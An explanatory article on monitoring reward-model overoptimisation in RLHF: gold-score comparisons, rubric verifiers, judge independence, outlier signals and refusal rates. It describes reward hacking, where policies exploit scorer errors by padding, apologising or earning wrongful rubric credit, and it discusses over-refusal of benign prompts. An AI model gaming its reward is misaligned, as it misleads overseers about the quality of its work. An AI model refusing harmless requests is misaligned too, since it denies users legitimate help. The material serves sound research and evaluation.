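# Tracking refusals, length and human win rate while optimising a reward model

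## What reward-model optimisation is and why its own score cannot check it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, as with a summary or a reply to an open question. People cannot grade every answer the model produces during training, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would choose. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A checkpoint is a version of the policy saved at one point in the run. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for answer quality, which nobody can compute directly.

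The reward model makes errors, so a policy can keep gaining proxy reward while its answers get worse, a stage of training called overoptimisation. To detect it, developers also track other measures, such as refusal rates, answer lengths, capability tests and comparisons by people or other models.

### From paired preferences to a score

The raw material is a set of comparisons: a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Developers usually convert these marks into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assigns each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, and takes the probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ to be

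$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual reward model as a language model with one small added layer that outputs a single number at the end of the answer. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over the comparisons, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. The loss is large when the rejected answer scores higher and close to zero when the chosen answer leads by a wide margin.

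The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no predicted preference. A proxy reward of 4.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and averages from two reward models are comparable only once they are on the same scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

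Reward models are also only moderately accurate. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models for several tasks and model sizes. Those with 3 billion parameters matched the human choice on about 71% of unseen summary pairs and 69% of unseen pairs from assistant dialogues. Some of the mismatches presumably reflect disagreement among raters, but the rest are reward-model errors that optimisation can exploit.

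### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with the altered policy. Most developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

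$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

To calculate the divergence, we draw answers from the trained policy, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under that policy than under the starting model, and average the results. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. If the trained policy always gave an answer that the starting model gave one time in fifty, the divergence would be $\log 50$, or 3.9 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which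 is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

KL divergence measures movement, and it is tempting to read it as a measure of risk. Theory gives that reading some support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of true quality with standard deviation $\sigma$ (here a spread, no longer the logistic function). They prove that a policy with divergence $K$, working from $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

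$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

in true quality, where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past roughly $K = \log(pM)$, then, more divergence raises the ceiling no further, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. But $p$ is a stylised quantity that no developer can look up, so the result explains why a limit exists without locating it for a particular run. Gao and colleagues add a practical objection: reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement. A policy can also drift in ways that have nothing to do with reward, which raises the divergence harmlessly, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal at low divergence.

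### Goodhart's law

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A starting model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives a good one, with a true acceptability of 0.9, 49% of the time, a middling one (0.6) another 49%, and a bad one (0.4) the remaining 2%. The reward model correctly ranks the good answer above the middling one, but a spurious feature makes it rank the bad answer highest. The bad answer is so rare that hardly anyone would notice this error in ordinary samples.

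When best-of-n is applied to those figures, a single sample has an average acceptability of 0.74. With four samples the average rises to 0.84, because the good answer usually displaces the middling one. With 16 it falls back to 0.76, and with 100 it falls to 0.47, because the bad answer then appears in most batches and is selected whenever it appears. The average proxy reward rises at every step.

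Not every error in a reward model has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to true quality plus a constant ranks all answers correctly, so no amount of selection does harm. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. For each unit the proxy gains, true quality rises by $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$, where $X$ is quality and $Z$ the noise. If the variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, and quality never falls. Quality can fall only if the errors are larger in the region towards which optimisation moves the policy. They give the example of answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may extend the rule to lengths at which it no longer holds. It is hard to know in advance whether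 a given reward model has errors of this sort, which is the reason to measure.

Changing the source of the reward does not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same analysis to rewards from an AI judge, which carry that judge's biases, and to automatic checkers such as unit tests, which pass a correct result regardless of how the model produced it.

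### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is easily confused with overfitting, but the two need different checks. A model overfits when it does well on its training data and badly on new data by the same measure. The standard test is to score it on data held back from training. In overoptimisation, the measure stops tracking the goal. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 9*, part of a course that accompanies his book, that the proxy reward then improves on held-out prompts too. He calls this a problem of measurement rather than generalisation, and cites the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 as the product of a run that looked healthy on its own metrics.

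The distinction is partly one of definition, since Gao and colleagues note that overfitting is itself a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. The remedies still differ. A thousand fresh prompts will expose a policy that has memorised its training prompts, but if the same reward model scores the answers, a bad answer like the one in the example above would still win. The KL curve does not help either. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes reward and KL together as the standard training dashboard and argues that both can look normal while quality declines. Gao and colleagues observed that decline only because they scored the policy with a second reward model that the policy was not trained to optimise.

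### What can go wrong with the answers

Skill loss is a decline in an ability the starting model had. Lambert cites work from 2024 in which heavy preference training improved chat performance but worsened mathematics and coding.

Style drift is a change in length, formatting or tone without a matching change in content. If the starting model answered in a paragraph, the trained model might give the same facts under headings and in numbered lists. Lambert considers this particular change an improvement because it makes the answer easier to read. Style drift is harmful mainly when the new style raises a score as if the content had improved.

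Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains proxy reward through errors in the reward model instead of by giving better answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy optimised against such a model can raise its score by apologising unnecessarily.

These problems can overlap. When a policy's answers grow longer because the scorer gives length too much weight, that is both style drift and reward hacking. It is also skill loss if the padding displaces a correct derivation.

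### What makes a measurement independent

A measurement can check the proxy reward only to the extent that its errors differ from the reward's. It should therefore not be part of the reward or share training data or a model family with the reward model, and developers should not use it to tune the run. The last condition is the easiest to break without noticing. A developer who compares twenty checkpoints on an outside score and keeps the highest has applied mild best-of-n selection to that score, and some of the winner's lead will come from luck or errors in the score.

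Few measurements fully meet these conditions. Eisenstein and colleagues show that a second reward model may be far from independent of the first. Their reward models for each task had the same architecture and fine-tuning data, and differed only in random seeds. Some pairs also shared a pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. When one reward model picked the best of $n$ answers, models from the same pretraining run scored those picks much higher than models from different runs did. A second reward model built on the same base will therefore understate the damage from optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a larger evaluator, but it had been trained on the same preference data, so they added a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not seen those data as a judge.

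Judges from other families have related weaknesses. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models, each on text from one large model, and had large models compare the results. They calculated how far each judge's win rate for the small model related to it exceeded that small model's average across two judges. In the pairing they studied most closely, the excess was 23.6% when the judge had written the training text, 8.9% when judge and writer belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they shared only a family. Another pairing showed almost no excess even when judge and writer were identical, so the size of the effect depends on the models. If an AI model labelled the preference data for a reward model, a judge from the labelling model's series is a doubtful check on that reward model.

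Using a judge model from a different company does not solve the problem either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The figure was higher for models from the same developer, but strong models also tended to make the same mistakes when they came from different companies. Because judges share errors, adding more of them helps less than it appears to. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) a second judge that differed only in its training seed added the equivalent of 0.11 of a judge.

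People are the most independent evaluators available, but they are not fully independent of the reward model. If raters tend to choose longer answers, a reward model trained on their choices learns to score longer answers higher, and a later panel of similar raters will approve of the longer answers that optimisation produces.

No single check covers every kind of damage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks alongside the reward. The table lists the measurements that suit repeated use during a run. A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which a checkpoint's answer beats a fixed baseline's, counting each tie as half a win. An LLM judge is a language model that makes the comparison in place of a person.

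| Measurement | What it costs | Damage it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent quality score (gold score) | A second scorer, run once on each sampled answer | Reward hacking, where the second scorer does not share the error |
| Refusal rate on harmless prompts | A fixed prompt set and a way to label refusals | Reward hacking through refusals that the scorer overrates |
| Response length and formatting | Almost nothing: counts on text the policy has already produced | Style drift |
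| Capability tests | Benchmark runs, mostly with automatic marking | Skill loss |
| Human win rate | The most: paid raters and many comparisons per checkpoint | Reward hacking, and any loss of quality that raters can see |
| LLM-judge win rate | At least two judge calls per prompt, one for each order of the answers | The same as the human win rate, subject to the judge's own errors |

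## Comparing the training reward with an independent score

The most direct check on a proxy reward is to score the same answers twice. A developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and has each one answer a fixed set of prompts kept out of training. The training scorer and a second scorer, which the policy never trains against, then mark every answer. The second scorer's result is called the gold score. Despite its name, it is only the best available estimate of quality, because the second scorer also makes errors.

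The developer can put the two scores on one scale by subtracting the starting model's average from each and dividing by the spread of the starting model's scores. The two curves typically rise together at first when plotted against training steps or KL divergence. Later the training reward keeps rising while the independent score flattens and sometimes falls.

Overoptimisation begins when the gold curve starts to fall. Harmless noise in the proxy is enough to open a gap between the two curves almost at once, even while the answers are improving, so a developer who stopped training at the first visible gap would give up real gains.

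### The experiment with a simulated judge

Gao and colleagues measured the two curves systematically in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. They therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. In each pair of answers, the one this gold model scored higher counted as the preferred answer. The team generated 100,000 such comparisons, held back 10% for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

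They described the gold score as a function of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting model. They take the root because KL behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n sampling the curve is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method, so a value of $\beta$ from one formula cannot be used in the other.

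The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero and the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain is entirely lost at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL of the peak.

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which is zero at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

The gold score returns to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times its KL. As Gao and colleagues note, the formula cannot hold very close to the start, because its slope becomes infinite there.

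Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. These values are invented, but they give a curve of the right shape:

| Distance $d$ | KL (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

The curve is flat at the top, so a developer who misses the exact peak loses little. Anywhere between 4 and 16 nats, the policy keeps at least 90% of the maximum gain. But the position of the peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it from 7.4 nats to 20.1. Choosing a stopping point by fitting the formula to the early part of a run would be risky, because a modest error in $\beta$ causes a large error in the estimated KL at the peak.

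The formulas predicted well in the setting that produced them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and the curve still fit when they later ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so optimisation against them did less harm. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner.

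In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward that a policy achieved at a given KL but left the gold score at that KL unchanged. The penalty worked like early stopping. A developer who compared the proxy rewards of penalised and unpenalised runs at equal KL would therefore see an improvement that was absent from the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

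The gold curve is also useful when developers replace the reward model during a run, training a new one on fresh comparisons. The proxy curve then breaks, because the new model has its own scale, while the gold curve continues. If a run of total length $d$ consists of $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the second formula gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

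In the example above, two rounds instead of one would add 0.94 to the gold score at $d = 2.72$, assuming that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

A more basic limit of their design is that the gold model stands in for people. People also choose answers that only appear to meet their needs, and scores from a simulated judge cannot reveal the resulting loss. Gao and colleagues also caution that reward models are substantially correlated with one another. The gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, so they probably shared more errors than a reward model shares with human raters.

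### Making a second scorer from the same preference data

A developer without access to a stronger model can still check the training reward by splitting the preference comparisons into two halves and training a separate reward model on each. The developer then trains the policy against one reward model and uses the other only to score the checkpoints. This method has been in use since at least 2022.

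If both models are well calibrated, the Bradley–Terry formula converts differences in their scores into predicted win rates. Suppose the training model scores a checkpoint 3 points above the starting policy and the test model scores it 1 point above. The training model's score then implies that raters will prefer the checkpoint 95% of the time, while the test model's implies 73%. At least one of these predictions must be wrong, and the higher one is more suspect because the policy was optimised against the training model.

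If the training reward and the independent score diverge, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to one half of the data. Agreement between them is much weaker evidence that the policy is not exploiting errors, because the two reward models share raters and usually a pretrained model, and therefore many of their errors. Splitting the data also leaves each model with only half the comparisons, which makes the training reward model easier to exploit.

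Gao and colleagues got better gold scores when they trained their reward models on more data, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

The bound described earlier, which Aouad and colleagues published in September 2026, suggests that with $M$ comparisons and a loose enough KL limit, the best achievable gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line.

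Given these results, the peak is unlikely to grow in proportion to the data or to its square root. The exact form is less certain, because plain $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better when the smallest proxy learned from noisy labels. Over the range tested, a 500-fold increase in data multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4, so the two curves are hard to tell apart.

By the same theory, a developer with 500 times as much data should raise the KL limit by about 6.2 nats. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and did not train a policy or use human labels. The size of the adjustment may not be the same in reinforcement learning, so a developer who changes the amount of data should repeat the gold comparison.

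### Runs against language-model judges

Many developers now train against a rubric instead of a learned reward model. A rubric is a prompt-specific list of weighted criteria, such as "names at least three symptoms". A language model, called the verifier, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share it marks as met. Two groups tracked this kind of reward against independent judges in 2026.

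In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, the model answered prompts from a separate benchmark, and the answers were graded by both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. The medical benchmark, HealthBench-Hard, has 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians.

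On the medical task, the gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Some of the medical decline may be due to chance. The gold score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, three points below its peak. But a run of 600 steps gives 30 evaluations, and the highest of 30 noisy measurements will usually be above the later average even if quality has not changed. Chance is very unlikely to explain the fall in science.

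Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy. At each step they dropped a random part of the rubric from the reward, so that the policy could not rely on any single criterion. Their results show how little the training reward reveals about the choice between runs. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600, in per cent:

| Run | Medical: reward in training | Medical: gold | Science: reward in training | Science: gold |
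|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 98.0 | 28.2 | 94.8 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 97.8 | 29.2 | 96.3 | 56.8 |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 97.6 | 30.1 | 95.7 | 57.4 |

In medicine, the run with the highest training reward had the lowest gold score. In science, training rewards differed by at most 1.5 points, while gold scores differed by 7. Each row is a single run, so the ranking of the two dropout settings is uncertain.

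An average gap also doesn't show what the policy is learning. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at individual criteria in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in medicine and science, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, three judges from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

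Their exploitation rate concerns only the criteria for which the policy has just begun to earn credit:

$$\text{exploitation rate}_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}.$$

The sums run over all criteria in all test prompts, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. $J_t$ is 1 if all three judges reject it. If the verifier newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject 130 of them, the rate is 65%.

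Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative because a criterion counts only if all three judges reject it.

The rate can be high even when most of the reward is correct, because it leaves out everything the policy had already learned, and few genuine gains may remain late in a run. A verifier that scores borderline answers inconsistently will also produce "new" credits by accident. The rate is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and comparing verifiers under the same training settings is more informative. HealthBench scores support the contrast between verifiers. With the weak verifier, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450, whereas with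 the strong verifier they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of a compound requirement, in 35% the verifier credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. This similarity is a reason to doubt any panel of language models, because its members may have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

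On a separate set of answers, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' marks with those of medical and scientific experts, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the panel's range. The panel was independent of both verifiers but more accurate than only the weak one.

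### What a falling gold curve proves

Yang and colleagues argue that the divergence can be trusted even though their gold judge is imperfect. They reason that a fixed bias in the judge would shift its whole curve by a constant but could not make the curve bend downwards while the proxy rises, so the bend must reflect a real loss of quality.

The argument is easy to check. Let $Q_t$ be the true quality at checkpoint $t$ and $b_t$ the gold judge's average error. The gold score is $G_t = Q_t + b_t$, and between checkpoints $s$ and $t$ it changes by

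$$G_t - G_s = (Q_t - Q_s) + (b_t - b_s).$$

The argument is valid if the error is the same at both checkpoints, because the last bracket is then zero and the gold score changes exactly as quality does.

A judge's error can change during training even if the judge applies the same rule throughout. Suppose a judge deducts 2 points for every 100 extra words, whether or not the words are useful. If the answers grow by 300 words and their true quality rises by 4 points, the judge's error changes by −6 points and the gold score falls by 2, although the answers have improved. The error changes because the policy has moved towards answers on which the judge errs more. Optimisation makes this shift likely, because it changes length, format and tone along with content.

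The opposite error, hiding a real decline, is more dangerous. If the judge favours longer answers, the curves may stay together while the answers get worse. Some policies also learn to get high scores from judges they never trained against. A rising gold curve is therefore weaker evidence that answers are improving than a falling curve is that they are getting worse.

Yang and colleagues concede that their argument does not cover errors that change with the policy, so they offer other evidence. They found that late answers from the full-rubric runs consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The dropout runs also did best on criteria that call for substance, such as comparisons and limitations in science. Both findings are consistent with a real decline. However, every late answer from the full-rubric science run reached the system's maximum length. These answers may well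 be worse, but the difference in length from early answers could also change the judge's errors. To check whether the judge's error stayed the same, the developer would need people to grade some early and some late answers.

### Same judges, no rubric

An accurate gold judge can still miss a decline in quality if it applies the same criteria as the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues showed this with the medical model trained under the strong verifier. They had the three panel models compare its answers with the starting model's, both with and without the rubrics. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not.

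The ratings given without the rubrics suggest why. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02. The facts that belong in an answer are easier to list than all the ways it could mislead, and the rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors or faults it should avoid. A policy can therefore get a higher reward by adding material, even if some of it is wrong.

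The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions. Judges working without a rubric had instructions to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is defensible for medicine, but it favours the starting model's shorter answers. The effect was also much smaller on HealthBench, whose rubrics penalise faults more heavily. There the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and a majority of the judges preferred the starting model on 57% of the prompts that did not end in a tie. The rubrics likely hid a real loss, although 78.4% is probably at the high end.

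Developers therefore need independent criteria as well as an independent judge. A stronger model using the training rubric detects credit that the verifier gave wrongly. Only a comparison without that rubric, or with one that other people wrote, can detect what the rubric left out.

### Signals that need no second judge

Having three frontier models mark every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that uses only the policy. It measures how differently the policy writes when it is given the rubric.

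The calculation begins by placing the rubric in the policy's instructions and drawing ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The policy then computes how probable each of these answers is, once with the rubric in view and once without it. The gap is the average difference between the two log-probabilities per token (a token is a word or part of a word):

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell_{\text{without}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o)\big],$$

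where $o$ is an answer and $\ell$ its average log-probability per token. The result is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, the gap closes towards zero. If training instead leads it into answers that merely satisfy the verifier, those answers should differ from the ones it writes when it knows the criteria, and the gap should stop closing.

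That is roughly what happened. In each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of that score. Under the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising to the end, so it gave no reason to stop. In medicine, with policies of three sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while choosing by training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. Ignoring the gap therefore did real but small harm in these runs.

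The gap cannot show problems that the rubric misses. Under the strong verifier it kept closing until the last checkpoint, but in medicine the judges rated that checkpoint's answers below the starting model's when they had no rubric. Measuring the gap also requires written criteria, which a conventional reward model does not have.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure based on outliers for learned reward models. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it. InfoRM is trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. Miao and colleagues observed that answers that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from the starting model's answers in this compressed space.

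They measure that distance with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely the starting model's answers spread in each direction. If $\mu$ is the average position of those answers and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, an answer at position $z$ has the squared distance

$$D^2 = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

$D^2$ increases more when an answer moves in a direction where the starting answers hardly vary than when it moves the same distance in a direction where they vary widely. If the starting answers follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so we can calculate how often it would exceed a given value by chance. With two dimensions, for example, only 1% of starting answers would have a $D^2$ above 9.21. The Mahalanobis outlier probability is the share of the trained policy's answers beyond such a threshold. With a 1% threshold, this share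 should stay near 1% for a healthy policy, and a steady rise during training is a warning sign.

Miao and colleagues report that exploitative answers appeared as outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. The outlier measure runs without a second judge, but its validation relied partly on one, because GPT-4 identified the exploitative answers. Since the measure detects difference, a policy that learns to answer far better than the starting model could also produce outliers. An answer could also exploit the reward model while looking ordinary in the compressed space. The measure's advantage over KL divergence is that it ignores many changes in wording unrelated to preference. It is best used as a lightweight check to help a developer decide when to obtain a proper gold score.

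### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the damage

Knowing before training which reward models are safe to optimise would save even more effort. The usual test has a reward model score a fixed set of answer pairs, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this accuracy predicts what happens under optimisation.

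They took 14 public reward models for mathematics, where the correctness of the answer can serve as the gold score. Each reward model selected the best of up to 1,024 answers. The team then fitted curves to the gold score, $f$, and the proxy, $g$, as functions of the distance $x = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and defined the degree of overoptimisation as

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

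with $k$ the end of the measured range. It is the area between the curves relative to the area under the gold curve. A value of zero means that the proxy tracked the gold score throughout.

How well a reward model's accuracy on a test predicted $\gamma$ depended almost entirely on how the test chose its pairs. When the test paired a correct solution by a person with an incorrect one by GPT-4, which is a common design, accuracy explained 1% to 3% of the variation in $\gamma$. When the test drew three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models, and counted a success only if the reward model ranked them properly, accuracy explained 84% to 94%. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could separate many of the pairs in the first design by length or style without recognising the error.

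Accuracy can therefore predict overoptimisation if the test resembles the comparisons the reward model will make in use. This finding comes from mathematics and best-of-n sampling, and it may be weaker where people disagree about which answer is better. The measure $\gamma$ also counts any gap between the curves, including one that opens while the gold score is still rising. Kim and colleagues caution against fitting a test too closely to $\gamma$. One test design that correlated with $\gamma$ at close to 0.9 predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well (0.74) than another design (above 0.83).

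The type of error a verifier makes matters as well as the number. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%, while the strong one agreed on 92% and wrongly credited 4.8%. A policy can learn to produce answers that earn wrongful credit, but it gains nothing from criteria that the verifier wrongly refuses. A developer choosing between two scorers of similar accuracy should therefore prefer the one that wrongly credits fewer criteria. The developer should still run the gold comparison once training begins, because no static test includes the answers that the optimised policy will produce.

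## Refusal rate

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a policy declines to answer. It can change quickly during reward-model optimisation, because refusals are easy to produce and some reward models score them too highly. An assistant should refuse some requests, so developers need separate rates for benign and harmful prompts. A single overall rate can hide large changes in both.

Suppose a test set has 900 benign prompts and 100 harmful ones, and a developer runs two checkpoints on it:

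| Checkpoint | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | All prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 18 (2%) | 90 (90%) | 108 (10.8%) |
| Later | 54 (6%) | 54 (54%) | 108 (10.8%) |

The two checkpoints have the same overall refusal rate, but the later one handles both harmless and harmful requests worse. It refuses three times as many harmless requests as the early checkpoint, an error called over-refusal. If it helps whenever it does not refuse, it also assists with 46 harmful requests, compared with 10 for the early checkpoint.

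The overall refusal rate also depends on the mix of prompts. With 500 prompts of each kind, it would fall from 46% to 30% even if the policy's behaviour hadn't changed, and a developer might conclude that the policy had become more helpful.

### Choosing the prompts

The benign prompts should include ordinary and borderline requests. Ordinary prompts, sampled from real use, show how often refusals disrupt normal work. Most policies refuse very few of them, so this rate may barely move even as a policy becomes more cautious. Borderline prompts are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and their refusal rate is more sensitive to a change in caution. Developers should report the two rates separately, because borderline prompts are rare in practice. If they make up 1% of requests and the policy refuses 30% of them, those refusals affect only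 0.3% of all requests.

The harmful prompts should include disguised requests as well as blunt ones, because a policy may still refuse a blunt request after it has started to answer the same request inside a story.

The best-known set of borderline prompts is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording, so a policy that reacts only to alarming words cannot do well on both. Later sets include OR-Bench (2024), which has an especially hard subset, and PHTest (2024), whose prompts were generated automatically. Fortress (2025) adds harmless questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics.

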